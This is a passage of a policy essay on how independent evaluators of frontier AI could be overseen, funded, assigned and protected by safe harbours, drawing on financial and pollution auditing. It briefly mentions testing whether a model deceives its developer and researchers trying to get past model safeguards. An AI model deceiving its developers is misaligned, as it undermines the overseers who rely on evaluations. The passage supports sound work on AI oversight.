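An AI evaluator has few of these advantages. Developers can release models without its approval, and outside the EU's official evaluations it usually has no legal right to question staff. It also has no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, by Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), argued that auditing can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. Evaluators such as METR have made progress in earning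 trust, but the consequences of a failed audit depend mostly on governments, customers and investors.

Auditors' legal rights to information didn't prevent fraud at Enron or Wirecard. An auditor that depends on its client may not ask difficult questions, and one that does ask can receive forged documents. So an AI law that copied section 499 would also have to change who chooses and supervises the evaluators.

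### An overseer for evaluators

In response to the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies and can fine or bar them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, check their work and refer serious violations for enforcement. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether both reached the same conclusion.

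The government would approve the body's standards, but the body could attract experts by paying more than a government agency. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove its board members, and that many members come from outside both AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry controls it.

An overseer of evaluators would help developers more directly than it would help evaluators. Developers could complain to it about leaks and poor work, but it couldn't punish a developer that hid evidence from evaluators. In American financial auditing, the Securities and Exchange Commission is responsible for punishing companies that hide evidence from their auditors. An AI overseer would need a partner with power over developers. Otherwise, evaluators would have to answer to one more body without getting better access.

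An overseer would also compete with evaluators for staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The overseer could start with a few inspectors who examined a small sample of evaluations each year.

The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a frontier developer's proposals for regulation, notes that the government could run the assessments itself. Because there are only about five frontier developers, this might be faster than building a private industry, and more independent. It would also remove evaluators' fear of losing a client. But the White House's request about the UK institute suggests that governments will sometimes let other interests decide which evaluators see a model. Private evaluators would therefore remain useful as a check on the official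 ones.

### Who pays and who chooses

Evaluators also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model". Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They calculated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Five developers would together contribute $50 million to $250 million a year.

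An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie also want rotation of assessors after a set period, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. METR works without payment from developers, but it still has to worry about whether they will invite it back. If a fund paid METR but OpenAI could veto its selection, that worry would remain. Developers should be able to object to an evaluator over a specific conflict of interest or security problem, but the fund or an arbitrator should decide whether the objection is valid.

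Pollution auditing offers good evidence that assignment can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied several hundred of these plants. For a randomly selected half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

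Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for one type of chimney pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assigning auditors would achieve alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is deceiving its developer, and Gujarat had many auditors to assign. For a specialised subject such as biological weapons, an AI fund might have only two or three qualified candidates. But repeated measurements could work even with a small pool. An overseer could have a second team rerun a few tests from each evaluation, so an evaluator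 that had been too generous would risk exposure.

Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend a particular way of paying auditors. Their options include payment by insurers, by business customers, and from a levy or a pool run by a regulator. Insurers have a reason to want accurate results because they pay for mistakes. If evaluators rotate frequently, each new one has to learn how the company works, and a developer could take advantage of the evaluator's inexperience. Having each new evaluator start some months before the previous one leaves would preserve some of that knowledge.

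### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a developer couldn't sue evaluators or close their accounts because of careful, honest testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection. Some companies' terms of service prohibited researchers from trying to get past a model's safeguards, even to look for threats to national security. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024. The EU's code of practice now gives some protection to evaluators who test released models.

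Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to be protected from lawsuits and account suspensions. The protection would apply only if the evaluator followed published rules, reported flaws responsibly and didn't take or misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of this without waiting for legislation.

A safe harbour would strengthen an evaluator's threat to leave, because the evaluator would lose less by ending the relationship. It could still test the public version of the model and publish the results. But the safe harbour wouldn't give it unreleased models, training records or conversations with staff, which are what a developer is most likely to withhold.

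Some proposals also use "safe harbour" to mean reduced liability for harm for developers who submit to an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, would attach consequences to breaches of a developer's other obligations. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn against granting broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people.

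A narrower shield could encourage developers to share information. The law could reduce a developer's liability after a thorough audit, unless the developer had withheld material information from the auditor. If the model later caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers would have a strong reason to look for anything the auditor hadn't seen, and in an American court they could demand the company's internal documents. The sanction would come too late to prevent that harm, but a developer deciding whether to hide a bad result would have to expect that lawyers who don't need its goodwill would search hard for it.
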